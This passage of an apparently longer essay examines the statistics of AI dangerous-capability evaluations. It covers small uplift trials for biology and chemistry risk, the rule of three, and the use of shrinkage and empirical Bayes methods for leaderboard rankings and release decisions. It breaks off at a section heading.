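A null result from a small trial should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model raises scores by half a standard deviation and an 80% chance that it has no effect. If a trial with ten people per group finds no significant effect, that 20% estimate should fall only to about 18%. The same result with 100 people per group would bring it below 2%.

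Even if both groups of ten had the same average, the confidence interval for the difference between them would run from −0.94 to +0.94 standard deviations. To rule out a worrying effect, a developer has to decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, then show that the whole interval lies below that limit.

Unequal groups make it even harder for a small trial to detect a difference. In June 2026 Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. A trial like that needs a true gap of about 2.2 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. By the usual test, only an observed gap of at least 1.6 standard deviations would count as significant, so a trial this small can produce a significant result only by showing a huge effect. That estimate is probably too high, for the same reason that early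 winners' leads on a leaderboard are.

### A small trial that gave a clear answer

A few people can be enough if the result is far from the level that would cause concern. To test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked PhD biologists to write a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virology task. They had 16 hours, and graders checked for 18 critical failures, each enough to ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures.

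The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures. The best protocol had two, and at most two people had fewer than four. With these scores, the standard deviation can't be much above 2.5, so the 95% interval for the average is at most about 2.7 to 5.9, well above Anthropic's mark of 1.8. Twelve people were therefore enough to show that biologists like these, working under these conditions, would not reach that mark on average, although one unusually able person still might.

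The trial was less informative about differences between models. Ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, 2.3 more than the Mythos Preview group. If the standard deviation was 2.5 in both groups, the margin of error on that gap is 2.2. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but chance could easily explain a difference of one failure.

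### Ten plans and the rule of three

In another test of Mythos Preview, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a biological catastrophe. There was no control group. Graders judged that none of the plans was both workable and substantially aided by the model. Anthropic would have treated even one such plan as a notable result.

The highest success rate p compatible with this result comes from the same calculation as for the staff survey with 0 of 16. For n independent attempts, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For ten attempts it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%, and the approximation improves as n grows. If 300 attempts produce no dangerous result, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts without a dangerous result.

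The table applies the exact formula to this trial and three other tests. The expert panels rated uplift from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert.

| Test | Sample | Result | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, expert panel | "over a dozen" (13 assumed) | No rating of 4 | Up to 21% of such experts giving a 4 |
| Mythos Preview, written plans | 10 people | No plan both workable and substantially aided | Up to 26% of such people succeeding |
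| Mythos 5, written plans | 5 teams of three | No plan free of critical gaps | Up to 45% of such teams succeeding |
| Mythos 5.1, chemistry panel | 3 experts | No rating of 4 | Up to 63% of such experts giving a 4 |

Anthropic concluded each time that the model had not crossed the second threshold, though it described the verdict on Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than earlier ones. It applied the safeguards for the first threshold to all three models without settling whether they had crossed it.

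How large a sample must be depends on what it has to rule out. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had said it would see a meaningful sign of the second threshold if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model a 4. If a third of all suitable experts would give it a 4, a random panel of 13 would include none of them only about one time in 200. The panel was therefore large enough for Anthropic's criterion. But that criterion would miss a model that gave exceptional help in one narrow specialty.

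### Why experts' tests are not a random sample

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and randomly sampled from the situations that matter, but expert tests meet neither condition.

Experts try what they think will work, so their tests can be harsher than ordinary use. If they are, the rule overstates the risk from a typical user. But a malicious user also chooses what to try, can copy an approach that worked for someone else, and may have months instead of 16 hours. A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring when someone can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

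Experts with similar training may also overlook the same things. All five teams in the Mythos 5 trial chose the same class of agent, so their plans were more like five versions of one test than five separate tests. If the teams overlooked the same things, even 45% is too low an upper limit.

The ratings can be wrong too. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. Testers also could not try out the designs, which Anthropic named as a limitation of its work on Mythos 5. The figures from the rule of three are therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty a test leaves, since they account only for the small number of attempts.

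### When the order of the teams reversed

In June 2026, Anthropic called the result of a six-team test its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the second threshold. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, and used Mythos 5 to work on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggested that the model could substitute for rare expertise.

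The top two of six teams would both be generalists one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, and about one time in eleven if specialists were still better by half a standard deviation. The result is therefore evidence against a large remaining advantage for specialists, but it can't show that the advantage has gone. It also doesn't show how much of the advantage the model removed, because no team worked without the model.

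In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of November's Mythos 5.2. Two specialist teams did slightly better than three generalist teams, though the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, so a weaker model is unlikely to explain the reversal, but different participants and chance could. Anthropic sensibly gave little weight to which group did better and concluded that generalists with the model largely made up for their lack of expertise.

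The September chemistry panel was even less stable. Two of the three experts thought Mythos 5.1 was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist (a score of 3), and the third gave it a 0. The median was 3, but it would have been 0 if one of the first two had agreed with the third. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, accepts Anthropic's verdict but objects that it relies too heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten. It recommends recruiting more experts and letting third parties check the evidence. The second recommendation may matter more, because the members of a larger panel can still share an error, as can the respondents to a larger staff survey.

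### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks.

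Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6, raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead.

A trial with 153 people was still too small because so few of them succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1, which the interval does not exclude. Given the actual success rate in the internet group, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and the researchers call it underpowered. The trial makes an increase of more than about 2.6 times unlikely, at least for novices like these using mid-2025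 models, but it doesn't support the claim that the models gave no useful help.

Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without (p = 0.059). People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 recorded steps, although these are not 22 separate pieces of evidence, because someone who fails early can't reach the later steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.)

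Uplift is easier to detect in computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, with an odds ratio of 4.16 and an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Those tasks needed no practical skill, so the two results don't conflict. We can't learn much from either about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

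### Should a small study aim for power at all?

Some researchers think that statistical power is the wrong goal for such studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure. Three of the five who used ChatGPT o1 completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The 95% interval for this 40-percentage-point gap runs from about −16 to +73. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet-only group had completed the procedure.

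The team argued that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal tests of significance to make sense. It recommended recording where people go wrong and how they use the model. For example, in preliminary sessions an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. An error like that is informative even without a hundred participants, and it points to a specific weakness that a later model might not have.

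*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) lists low power among the threats to a study's validity. Small studies miss most real effects and exaggerate those they find. The guidelines therefore recommend calculating the sample size in advance and requiring p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. In their example, a trial with 30 people per group has less than a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. That is correct for the 0.005 threshold, but at 0.05 the chance is about a third. The Los Alamos pilot could not have met the stricter threshold, because even the most extreme possible result, five successes against none, gives p = 0.008.

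The two positions are partly about different uses. The guidelines also recommend collecting interviews and chat logs, and Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that a larger study is better, all else being equal. Their case against statistical power rests on the assumption that nobody will use the study for a "go/no-go" decision. That assumption is reasonable for a pilot meant to find out how people use a model. But developers do use trials to help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a trial's statistical power matters when they treat a null result as reassurance.

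For example, they suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, about 100 people should use the model to detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. But at that success rate, there is a 37% chance that all 100 people will fail. By the rule of three, a study needs about 300 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The guidelines' strict significance threshold makes it easier to miss a real effect, which may be the worse mistake in a test for danger. With ten people per group, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts the chance of detecting a gap of 1.3 standard deviations from 80% to about 43%. The stricter threshold guards against claiming effects that don't exist, a sensible priority in a new field with many exaggerated findings. For a release decision, the guidelines' suggestion of equivalence testing is more useful. It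 checks whether the whole confidence interval lies below a chosen limit.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A false "safe" verdict can put a dangerous model in the hands of people who will misuse it, and the harm may be irreversible. The developer can usually correct a false "dangerous" verdict later, although that error adds expense and delay and keeps a useful tool from people with good reasons to use it.

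If both costs could be estimated, extra safeguards would be worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeded

cost of a false "dangerous" / (cost of a false "dangerous" + cost of a false "safe").

If wrongly calling a model safe is 50 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, the cutoff is 1/51, or about 2%. In the earlier example, a null result with ten people per group left an 18% chance of a moderate uplift. If an uplift of that size would be dangerous, the developer should still add the safeguards. With 100 people per group, a null result would have left a chance just below the cutoff.

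A developer that can't recruit 100 people can accept more false alarms instead. For example, it could investigate further whenever the group with the model leads by a margin that chance alone would produce at most one time in five. With ten people per group, it would then notice an uplift of half a standard deviation about 60% of the time instead of 18%, but it would also investigate one in five harmless models unnecessarily.

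Anthropic took a similar approach with Mythos 5. Although it judged the model to be below the second threshold, it released the public version, Claude Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biology research. Requests that trigger the filters go to an older model in some of Anthropic's products and fail by default for developers who use its programming interface. Anthropic acknowledged that it had prioritized broad coverage over precision to launch sooner, so some legitimate researchers will have lost access to help they needed. It planned to give vetted users Mythos 5's full biology abilities, which would reduce the harm from a false alarm without requiring a more certain judgment of the model's danger.

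## Would shrinkage improve rankings, and is it safe to use for safety verdicts?

Shrinkage would make scores based on few votes more accurate and keep some new models from ranking first by luck. It would change little on Arena's main text board, where new models tend to have about 3,000 votes. It is risky for safety verdicts because it makes an unusually dangerous model look more like its safer predecessors.

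### Stein's result

The usual way to estimate the quality of 18 models is to use each model's own average rating. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that, for three or more averages, another method always has a smaller expected total error, even when the quantities are unrelated.

James and Stein published a simple version in 1961. Suppose there are k averages, each with standard error s, and g is any value chosen in advance. Then

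estimate = g + (1 − (k − 2) × s² / S) × (own average − g),

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the averages and g. If the averages lie close together, S is small and the formula moves them a long way towards g. A bad choice of g does little damage, because S is then large and the averages hardly move. Most users set g to the mean of all the averages, which changes k − 2 to k − 3 and requires at least four averages.

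The guarantee holds only if the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same known standard error, and if success is measured by the sum of the squared errors.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times in the 1970 season. They used these early results to predict each player's batting average, the share of at-bats that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. They first put the averages on a scale where all the errors were about equal, then moved each one toward the group's mean, keeping 21% of its original distance. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error on that scale from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was more accurate than the raw average for 15 of the 18 players.

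Shrinkage worked well here because the early differences between players were mostly luck. The 18 averages had a standard deviation of 0.070, and chance alone would have produced about 0.066.

The guarantee covers only the total error, however, and the estimate for one player can get worse. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, who was known to be an exceptional hitter. He started with an average of .400, the formula cut this to .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. In the worst case, a single player's expected squared error could be 4.6 times as large as with the raw average. To reduce this risk, Efron and Morris tested a version that limits how far any estimate can move from the raw average. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors, Clemente's estimate was .351, and the total error was still only a third of that from raw averages.

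### Weighting a model's own votes

The James–Stein formula moves every average by the same proportion, which suits players with 45 at-bats each but not models with very different numbers of votes. Empirical Bayes gives each model its own weight:

shrunken score = group average + weight × (own score − group average),

weight = between-model variance / (between-model variance + squared standard error).

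The between-model variance describes how much the models' true scores differ. Nobody can observe it directly, but it is roughly the variance of the published scores minus their average squared standard error. If the scores have a standard deviation of 45 and their squared standard errors average 425, the between-model variance is 45² − 425, or 1,600, which is a standard deviation of 40 points. *Empirical Bayes for multiple sample sizes* (Said, 2017) derives the same weight from Bayes's theorem, using the example of a film site whose top title has only two ratings. Said notes that actuaries and animal breeders discovered the method independently.

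Suppose the models on a leaderboard average 1,400 points with a spread of 40. A new model has 1,480 points and a standard error of 40 (about 75 votes). Its weight is 1,600 / (1,600 + 1,600), or 0.5, so its score shrinks to 1,440. An established model has 1,460 points and a standard error of 5. Its weight is 1,600 / 1,625, or 0.985, so its score falls only to 1,459 and it moves ahead of the new model.

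The reversal is reasonable if the newcomer is a typical member of this group. Based on the two raw scores alone, the newcomer has about a 69% chance of being the better model. Taking the other models into account reduces that to 25%, because true scores of 1,480 are rare in the group and lucky results from 75 votes are common.

Shrinkage quickly loses its effect as votes come in. If the newcomer's raw score stayed at 1,480, it would overtake the established model after about 210 votes:

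| Newcomer's votes | Standard error | Weight on its own score | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 40 | 0.50 | 1,440 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.80 | 1,464 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.93 | 1,474 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 0.98 | 1,478 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.99 | 1,479 |

At 3,000 votes the correction is 2 points, which is less than the margin of error. A spread of 40 is also probably too small for a board that includes old models, and a larger spread would shrink scores even less. The method is more useful when there are few votes, as in a small expert panel or a company's internal comparison of test versions.

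### When shrinkage leaves the order alone

Shrinkage can't change the order of models that have the same standard error and shrink towards the same average, because it reduces every distance from that average by the same factor. If both models in the example had a standard error of 40, their scores of 1,480 and 1,460 would become 1,440 and 1,430. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) notes that with equal errors the order stays the same whatever distribution the true scores follow. A panel that gives every model the same number of ratings would therefore get more accurate scores from shrinkage but the same ranking.

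Shrinkage is still useful because it improves the scores. In the earlier example of 27 private variants, it would cut the winner's lead over its family's average from about 46 points to 35, removing the part expected to come from luck.

Shrinkage changed the ranking of cities in Efron and Morris's study of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above the expected level, but its standard error was 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced its excess to 3.5% and moved it from first to twelfth. The second-place city had a much smaller standard error, so its excess fell only from 21% to 19%, and it moved into first.

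At least one ranking based on human votes already uses a form of shrinkage. *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI agents on data-science work, fits the Bradley–Terry model with a ridge penalty. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared scores, so a model gets an extreme score only when the votes strongly support one. Using this penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that true scores follow a bell curve around the average. It also prevents a model that has won all its early votes from getting an infinite score.

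### Tests on automated scores

Most tests of shrinkage on AI data use automated scores, where a program checks each answer against a key. In an early test, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's accuracy on narrow topics, some with as few as ten questions. They shrank each topic's score towards a prediction based on features such as which model was answering and how confident it was. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times and compared the estimates with scores on the full datasets.

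Shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by an average of 30% compared with using each topic's own score, about as much as adding 43% more questions would have. The 95% confidence intervals were 20% narrower, but their coverage was slightly worse, with most containing the right answer at least 90% of the time. On one set of text-generation tasks with plenty of questions per topic, however, shrinkage raised the error from 0.0010 to 0.0016.

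Much larger gains are possible when the aim is to predict many attempts from a few. A model that solves a task 95% of the time has only a 5% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row, but it has a 77% chance of succeeding in all five of five trials, which might suggest that it never fails. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) avoids this mistake by first estimating how success rates vary across all the tasks in a benchmark. With five trials per task, its method cut the average error in predicting results over 60 attempts from 13.7 to 1.4 percentage points on a large set of science questions, and from 14.8 to 6.6 on one set of competition mathematics.

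On a 30-problem mathematics test, Tironi and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the reference value for all 20 models. However, the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, and the reference value was itself an estimate from 80 trials. They recommend direct estimates once the number of trials reaches the number of attempts of interest.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2026) apply similar methods to coding tasks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. They found that explicitly modeling a group of tasks that never succeed was particularly informative on data where many tasks had success rates near zero. For a dangerous request, the difference between never succeeding and very rarely succeeding could be decisive, and a few failed attempts can't show which is the case.

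Shrinkage can also fail to help. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) shrank forecasts towards the average for a cluster of related questions and found no meaningful improvement in accuracy, even after trying several versions of the formula. One likely reason is that related questions don't necessarily have similar probabilities.

### A test on Arena's votes

The most relevant test, in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* by Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), used people's votes from Arena. It covered 298 pairs of models with at least 100 usable votes each, about 41,000 votes in total. The researchers estimated each pair's win rate from 20% of the votes, typically about 28 per pair, and checked the estimate against the full count. They repeated this with 200 random splits.

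Ling and colleagues also tested methods that use a reward model, which can predict the hidden votes but makes biased predictions. They used the visible votes to estimate the bias for each pair of models, then shrank those estimates using information from all the pairs.

| Method | Average width of 95% interval | Intervals that missed |
|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | 36 percentage points | 4.4% |
| Votes with shrinkage | 32 | 3.7% |
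| Votes and reward model, no shrinkage | 35 | 4.9% |
| Votes and reward model, shrunken bias (bell curve) | 27 | 6.1% |
| Votes and reward model, shrunken bias (any shape) | 26 | 9.6% |
| Reward model alone | 15 | 58.1% |

Shrinking the human win rates narrowed the intervals by 11%, about as much as collecting 27% more votes would have, without making them miss the true value more often. Adding the reward model also gave narrower intervals, but they missed too often, especially in the version that made no assumption about the shape of the biases.

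The miss rates in the table are probably too low, because the full count used to check each estimate included that estimate's own votes. Ling and colleagues measured win rates for separate pairs of models and didn't test whether shrinkage would have predicted a later leaderboard better, which is what Arena would most need to know. Anyone with dated votes could run that test by shrinking each model's score after its first 1,000 votes and comparing the resulting ranks with those after 10,000.

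*PEBS* (2026) applies shrinkage to individual human raters instead of models. It adjusts a reward model's scores to each person's habits, such as a tendency to give high marks, and shrinks the adjustment for people who have given few ratings. It reports better-calibrated predictions when raters differ. That result is useful for training but is only indirect evidence about rankings.

### The strong newcomer

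Shrinkage lowers a new model's high early score whether the model is exceptionally good or was just lucky in its first comparisons. If the new model's true score is 1,480, shrinking its estimate to 1,440 makes it 40 points too low. The usual reply is that shrinkage corrects lucky scores more often than it makes this error.

*Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) tested shrinkage on data from 17 Facebook experiments. Each experiment compared between 3 and 72 versions of a message, such as a request to update an email address. The paper treated the original results, from more than 20 million people, as the truth and simulated smaller samples. Shrinkage cut the mean squared error by about 15% on average and didn't raise it in any experiment. Estimates became more accurate for about 90% of the individual versions, but they became less accurate for some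 of the most extreme ones, whose confidence intervals also missed the true value more often.

Dimmery and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because it guards against exaggerating how good the apparent winner is. But Facebook was testing minor variations on one message, so no version was likely to be far better than the rest. New AI models are often better than the average of those already on the leaderboard, and shrinking their scores towards that average makes them look worse than they should.

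A better target would reduce the problem. The formula works just as well if the group average is replaced by a prediction for the particular model, as in the test by Fogliato and colleagues. The newcomer's 75 votes give quite different scores depending on the target:

| Target | Average | Spread | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models on the board | 1,400 | 40 | 1,440 |
| Models released this season | 1,450 | 30 | 1,461 |
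| The developer's recent models | 1,470 | 15 | 1,471 |

With either of the last two targets, the newcomer again ranks above the established model at 1,459. The order therefore depends on the target, and statisticians could reasonably disagree about which one to use.

Using the developer's record may also be unfair. If an unknown company's earlier models averaged 1,380 with a spread of 40, its new model would get 1,430 from the same votes that gave the famous company's model 1,471. The adjusted score may be the best prediction for a buyer who has to choose today, but it would be a poor basis for a public leaderboard, where an unknown company should be able to prove itself through votes. A prediction based on release date treats developers more equally, although it still assumes that progress continues at its recent pace.

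With more votes, the choice of target would matter less. If the newcomer's raw score were still 1,480 after 1,000 votes, shrinking it toward any of the three targets in the table would give a score between 1,474 and 1,477.

### The best score and the best rank

Sorting models by their shrunken scores doesn't always give the best ranking. After shrinkage, the newcomer's estimate is 1,440 with a remaining uncertainty of about 28 points, and the established model's is 1,459 with an uncertainty of 5. The established model is the better choice on average. But the newcomer is the better one to investigate if the goal is to find a model that is truly above 1,480, roughly the top 2% of the group, because it has an 8% chance of being that good and the established model has almost none.

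*Consistency of Ranking Estimators* (2019) explains that ranking by shrunken score maximises the expected total value of the models at the top, while ranking by expected rank minimises the expected number of pairs in the wrong order. A model's expected rank is one plus the sum of each rival's probability of being better. *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) shows how to calculate it from paired comparisons like Arena's, although its own data are citations.

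*Invidious Comparisons* (2020) found that when some scores are more precise than others, ranking by the probability of exceeding a cutoff is a better way to choose a top group than ranking by the shrunken score. In *Making the cut*, Henderson and Newton (2013) designed a rule that maximises the expected overlap between the reported top list and the true one, whatever the length of the list. They warn that other methods can fill the top places with units just because their scores are uncertain or just because they are well measured.

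These rules also have drawbacks. *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems* (2016) objects that methods based only on rank treat swapping two nearly identical units as seriously as swapping two very different ones. On a board where six models are within 6 points of each other, avoiding every swap matters much less than avoiding swaps between models with very different scores. A buyer would probably find the shrunken score and its margin of error more useful than any single list of ranks.

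### Two failures in 20 tests

In a safety test, shrinkage can turn a warning into a pass. Suppose a developer's earlier models gave dangerous help in about 1% of expert tests, and a new model does so in 2 of 20. The new model's raw failure rate is 10%, but with so few tests the true rate could be much higher. The 95% upper bound from the new tests alone is about 28%, because a model with that true rate would still fail two or fewer of 20 tests 5% of the time.

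To combine the new tests with the earlier record, the developer needs a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates are plausible before testing. A common choice for a rate is the Beta distribution. Beta(1, 99) has an average of 1% and carries the weight of 100 tests. Updating it only requires adding the new failures and the new tests:

(1 + 2) / (100 + 20) = 2.5%.

This is equivalent to adding 100 tests, with one failure, to the new model's results. Under this prior, a typical model's true failure rate is within about a percentage point of 1%, and only about one model in 34,000 has a rate above 10%. A handful of earlier models could not justify so strong a claim, even if their average failure rate was exactly 1%.

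The new result is also surprising under this prior, which gives only a 2.7% chance of two or more failures in 20 tests. The new model may have been unlucky, or it may be a different kind of model from its predecessors. Someone could allow for the second possibility by assigning a 90% chance that the new model resembles its predecessors and a 10% chance that its failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. After two failures, the chance that the model is different rises to 19%. The table compares this and other assumptions, and its last column gives the probability that the new model's failure rate exceeds a promised limit of 5%.

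| Assumption before the 20 tests | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound | Chance the rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 1%, weight of 100 tests | 2.5% | 5% | 6% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the model is different | 4.6% | 17% | 22% |
| Average 1%, weight of 10 tests | 7.0% | 16% | 60% |
| Average 1%, weight of 2 tests | 9.2% | 21% | 72% |
| Any rate equally likely | 13.6% | 27% | 92% |

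Using an upper bound doesn't protect against a bad prior. With the strong prior, the bound is only 5%, but allowing a 10% chance that the prior doesn't apply more than triples it.

Some evidence supports using weak priors. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted results for 79 combinations of an AI system and a benchmark, starting from public results and adding up to 31 new outcomes. Of the five weights they tried for the public results, a weight equal to two observations worked best. With a weight of 32, the prediction error was 14% higher overall and still 10% higher after 31 new outcomes. Starting from the public results was no better overall than starting from a plain 50%.

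That comparison was not a strong test of borrowing, though. In 46 of the 79 cases, the same system had too few earlier results, so the researchers used a general average that was itself close to 50%. Success rates also vary more between benchmarks than failure rates might between versions of one model on the same safety test. And Ergun and colleagues didn't check how often their uncertainty intervals contained the true rate, which matters most for a safety verdict.

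### When earlier models are a fair guide

Borrowing from earlier models makes sense if, before seeing the results, nobody had a reason to expect the new model to be safer or more dangerous than the others. Statisticians call such models exchangeable. A minor update with the same safeguards, tested on the same prompts by the same experts, might be close to exchangeable with its predecessors. There should also be enough earlier models to show how much their failure rates vary, and the new results should look compatible with the old ones.

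A major new model usually doesn't meet this standard. Developers test it because it may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. Those predecessors may have given dangerous help in only 1% of tests because they weren't capable of more, and if so, their results don't help predict how a more capable model will behave. Averaging in the results for weaker models would have made Anthropic's hesitant verdict on Claude Mythos 5 look more reassuring without making it more reliable.

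The record can mislead in other ways. Developers may have fixed the particular failures that earlier tests found, so that a new model passes those tests but has other faults. They may also have replaced easy tests with harder ones, which might raise the failure rate even if the model is no worse.

The case for borrowing evidence is strongest when tests are expensive. Without it, a developer needs 59 tests with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 5%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% still has a 45% chance of failing at least one. A developer who ignores a good safety record therefore has to run many more expert tests or accept many false alarms.

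Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a more cautious way to use a record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits those statements, and reports the result least favourable to the system. Such work also covers systems that replace older ones. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate worst-case probabilities that software will keep working without failure.

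In the example, an assessor who could justify a prior average of 1%, but any prior weight from 2 to 100 tests, would report an upper bound of 21%, not 5%. This prevents a developer from choosing the assumption that makes its model look safest, though someone must still decide which priors to include.

### From an estimate to a release decision

A release decision shouldn't depend on whether the best estimate is below the limit. Suppose a new model's true failure rate is 10%, twice the promised limit. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the estimate after 20 tests is below 5% unless the model fails at least five, so the model would pass 96% of the time.

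Stein's guarantee gives no protection here. It concerns the total squared error over all the models, in which an estimate that is too low counts as much as one that is too high. In a safety decision the two errors have very different costs, and an accurate average over many harmless models doesn't make up for missing a dangerous one. (Hospital rankings that use shrinkage face a similar objection.)

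A better approach is to compare the probability of danger with the harm each error would cause. If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, as in the earlier example, the cutoff for adding safeguards is about 2%. After two failures in 20 tests, the chance that the failure rate is above the 5% limit is at least 6% under every assumption in the table. The developer should therefore add safeguards or keep testing, even if it fully trusts the earlier record and its best estimate of the failure rate is only 2.5%.

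The prior still has to be defensible. With Beta(1, 99), the chance that the new model exceeds the limit is 0.6% before anyone has tested it, so it would pass with no tests. It would also pass after one failure in 20 tests, which raises the chance to 1.6%. A developer that wants to use the earlier record should therefore also calculate the result without it. If the model passes only because of that record, the developer has mainly shown that its previous models were safe.

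## What do hierarchical models add?

A hierarchical model applies shrinkage to several kinds of difference at once, such as those between AI models, topics and raters. It gives usable scores for topics with few votes, and it widens the intervals when the votes come from only a few people. But a panel of three is too small to show how much people's tastes vary, so the result depends heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

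### One formula for every vote

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single score, whoever is voting and whatever they asked. A hierarchical version adds two adjustments:

strength of A = A's score + A's adjustment for the topic + A's adjustment for the rater.

B's strength has the same three parts, and the difference between the two strengths replaces d in the formula for the win probability. Suppose A's score is 20 points above B's. On legal questions, A's adjustment is +15 and B's is −5, so A's lead grows to 40 points. If one rater dislikes A's style (−30) and likes B's (+10), that lead disappears, and the rater should choose A on about half of the legal questions.

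Taken literally, this formula has far too many unknowns. With 30 AI models and 1,000 raters there are 30,000 rater adjustments, most of them with no votes behind them. A hierarchical model deals with this by assuming that each set of numbers comes from its own bell curve:

- scores: centred on the average of all models, with spread σ(model)
- topic adjustments: centred on zero, with spread σ(topic)
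- rater adjustments: centred on zero, with spread σ(rater)

The fit estimates the three spreads from the votes, together with everything else. The analyst supplies only a prior for each spread.

### How the fit decides how much to pool

Suppose an AI model has 100 votes in each of eight topics, which gives each topic's result a standard error of about 35 points. On legal questions it does 60 points better than its overall score. How much of that to believe depends on the other seven topics. If all eight results vary by about 35 points, chance explains the variation and the topics probably don't differ. If they vary by more, the excess is real:

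| Standard deviation of the eight results | Estimated true spread | Share of the 60 points kept | Legal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 points | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 40 points | 19 | 23% | +14 |
| 80 points | 72 | 81% | +49 |

In the last row, the true spread is √(80² − 35²). The share kept is the shrinkage weight from the previous section. With 3,000 votes on legal questions instead of 100, the middle row would keep about 90% of the 60 points.

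A Bayesian fit does all this in one step and considers a range of values for the spread. A computer draws thousands of sets of scores, adjustments and spreads, favouring sets that fit the votes well and agree with the priors. The middle 95% of the draws for a score form its credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. If A's score is above B's in 90% of the draws, A has a 90% chance of being the better model. Because the draws include some larger spreads, even the first row's legal adjustment would be slightly above zero.

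### Raters who judge more than once

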